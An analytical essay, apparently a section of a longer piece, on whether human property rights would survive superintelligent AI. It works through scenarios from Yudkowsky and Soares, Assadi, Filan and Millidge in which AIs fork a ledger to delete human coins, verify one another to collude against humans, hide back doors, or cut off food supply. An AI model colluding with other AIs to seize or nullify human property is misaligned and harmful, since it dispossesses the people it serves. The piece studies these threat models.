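AIs may honour human claims simply because developers train them to. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests this in a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen's sceptical essay about property surviving superintelligence. If developers can make AIs follow written specifications, the AIs will probably obey the law, since the specifications will probably tell them to. Money might then survive because the rich people in charge want to keep it and nobody has time to replace it. Alexander presents this as one of several possible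 futures.

### Can a rule exclude only humans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to destroy humanity unless people stop its development, doubt that AIs would see the seizure of human property as a threat to their own. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. Two AIs might also build trust in ways humans can't, by inspecting each other's minds for any intention to steal or by jointly building a third AI that both trust to represent them. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

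They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions. The humans would predictably take control, though it would be hard to say when or how.

A rough calculation, which neither side makes, helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose humans hold a fraction *h* of the coins and a fork leaves them out. Each AI's share of the coins then grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *h*). But each AI also thinks there is a probability *q* that the precedent will lead to a later fork that leaves it out too, costing it everything. On average, joining the fork pays if

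(1 − *q*) / (1 − *h*) > 1, which simplifies to *q* < *h*.

If humans hold 10% of the coins, the AIs gain nothing on average by leaving the ledger once they put their own risk, *q*, at 10% or more. Assadi's argument requires a substantial *q*. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs that can verify one another could bring *q* close to zero, and then even a small human holding would be worth taking. The calculation leaves out the disruption of switching ledgers and any damage humans could do by disabling machines, both of which would make the fork less attractive.

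The size of *q* should depend on how the AIs justify leaving humans out. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host Daniel Filan suggests that AIs could exclude anyone who produces nothing, a rule under which working AIs would seem to be safe. Assadi replies that newer models will eventually make today's AIs obsolete too. They will then be living on their savings, like the humans, and the rule will apply to them. Filan finds it plausible that AI progress will continue long enough for this to matter.

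Some AIs might be sure that they will never become obsolete. Filan imagines that they make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. Assadi thinks the weaker ones might strike, or at least demand higher wages, if they saw humans lose everything, which could make seizing human property not worth it. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first.

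A rule that named only humans would probably cause less fear, because an AI can become obsolete but can't become human. Assadi questions why AIs would divide the world that way, when they could form coalitions that include some humans and exclude some AIs. He thinks the division would become obvious mainly if humans denied AIs any rights. He may be right while humans and AIs work in the same organisations, but it is harder to see why the division would stay unimportant after humans had stopped contributing to any of them.

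Assadi also doubts that AIs can easily verify one another. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one side could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to read. If only the most capable AIs managed this, the others would still have reason to fear that their own claims would be ignored next, and Alice would have some allies.

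Even if almost every AI preferred to stay, a few might not. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing something from humans, and that the first seizure might give the others less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system.

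He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes so capable that it needs nobody else. He puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they don't. He expected gradual progress partly because the abilities of AI models were so uneven in January 2026, and the models have improved a great deal since.

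### Hiding which coins belong to humans

Cryptography might give the AIs' fear a stronger basis by making human and AI owners hard to tell apart. A public key doesn't show whether a person or a machine holds the matching private key. Ledgers such as Monero also hide senders, recipients and amounts, so the designers of a fork couldn't just look up which balances belong to humans.

Suppose there are a million addresses with equal balances, and humans own 100,000 of them. The designers have a method that identifies 90% of the human addresses but wrongly flags 5% of the AI ones. They would delete 90,000 human addresses and 45,000 AI addresses, so a third of the deleted addresses would belong to AIs. Each of the remaining 865,000 addresses would have a share about 16% larger.

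An AI that can't keep running without its savings might reject a 5% chance of losing everything in return for a 16% gain. But the AIs as a group would gain about 10%, because when one AI loses its coins, the others' shares grow. They would gain from any method that picks out humans better than chance. Hiding the owners therefore works only if AIs are cautious about large losses, or if the mistakes do enough damage to trade.

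The designers could avoid most of these mistakes by asking AIs to register. Each AI would sign a message with its old key and pass a test that no human could, such as solving a thousand difficult problems in a second. But Alice's AI agent could pass the test for her. The designers would then have to find out whom each agent works for, and if AIs can inspect one another's minds, her agent might not be able to hide that it works for her.

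Human owners also leave traces in what they buy, as well as in the exchange and tax records that could expose a decoy wallet. A wallet address used to buy insulin and school shoes probably belongs to a human. A ledger like Monero's hides such patterns from outsiders, but a shop that ships the shoes still needs a delivery address.

Producers can also exclude humans without identifying any coins. They could accept every coin on the ledger and still refuse to deliver food to people's homes, or stop growing food because a data centre would pay more for the land. Alice's balance would be safe, but she couldn't buy what she needed with it.

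Joint ownership might protect Alice better. Suppose she and a thousand AIs put their coins into one fund, under a contract that keeps each member's share secret. A fork that deleted the fund's balance would hurt all of them. The AI members could still move their coins to a new fund without her, but each would have to reveal itself and trust the others to do the same. The AIs would also need a reason to join a fund with humans, which they are most likely to have early on, while humans still own most of the capital.

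### A secure claim on a shrinking share

Suppose this all works, and AIs never exclude anyone. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that humans would still lose most of their economic power, even if they began with all the capital and everything stayed peaceful. If the original owners lose just 1% of their share of the world's capital to newcomers in each round of investment, their share after *n* rounds is

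0.99ⁿ.

An ownership share that shrinks by 1% each round halves in about 69 rounds and falls to a tenth in about 230. Millidge thinks existing owners usually keep less than half of the new value, rather than 99%. If they lost half of their share each round, they would have less than 1% of it left after seven rounds. Faster growth also makes the rounds shorter.

The leak can happen without cheating. Suppose humans rent out every machine for 10 a year. One AI can earn 10.5 with a machine and another can earn 15. The second AI keeps 5 a year, and before long it can buy a machine. To prevent this, the owners would have to know what each machine was worth to each AI and charge exactly that much. This is hardest when the industry is new and the AIs understand it better than the owners do.

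Investing in the whole economy wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Most growth tends to come from new companies, and an index fund mostly holds established ones. The most successful new companies may also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares. Even where humans own shares, Millidge expects AI managers to know far more about the business than the owners do, so the owners may lose practical control long before they lose the shares.

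Humans who keep all their wealth in bitcoin can still gradually lose their share. Nobody can dilute Alice's holdings by creating extra coins, but she has to spend some of them on food. If humans earn nothing and spend 1% of their remaining coins each year on things that AIs make, the human share of all bitcoin halves in the same 69 years, even if nobody steals any.

Humans could grow richer even as their share of wealth shrinks. If total wealth grew by 10% each round, it would be about 718 times as large after 69 rounds, and humans with half of it would be about 359 times as rich as when they started. Millidge thinks people might well live far better than they do now. They would still have to bid against AIs for things that growth can't easily multiply, such as land. The share itself also matters for Christiano's hope that humans could keep most of their influence over the long-run future.

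The human share of wealth falls towards zero only if wealth flows from humans to AIs and none flows back. If humans lost 1% of their wealth to AIs each round, and AIs paid back 0.25% of theirs, for example through taxes, the human share would stop falling at 20%, where the two amounts are equal. Millidge expects human political power to outlast economic power, and thinks welfare states may pass on some of the surplus. But a tax would work only if the AIs obeyed whoever collected it.

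Millidge would rather prevent the decline by stopping AIs from becoming independent economic agents that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way. That conflicts directly with Assadi's proposal. If AIs own nothing, humans keep a much larger share, but the AIs have no coins of their own to protect when someone proposes a ledger that omits Alice's.
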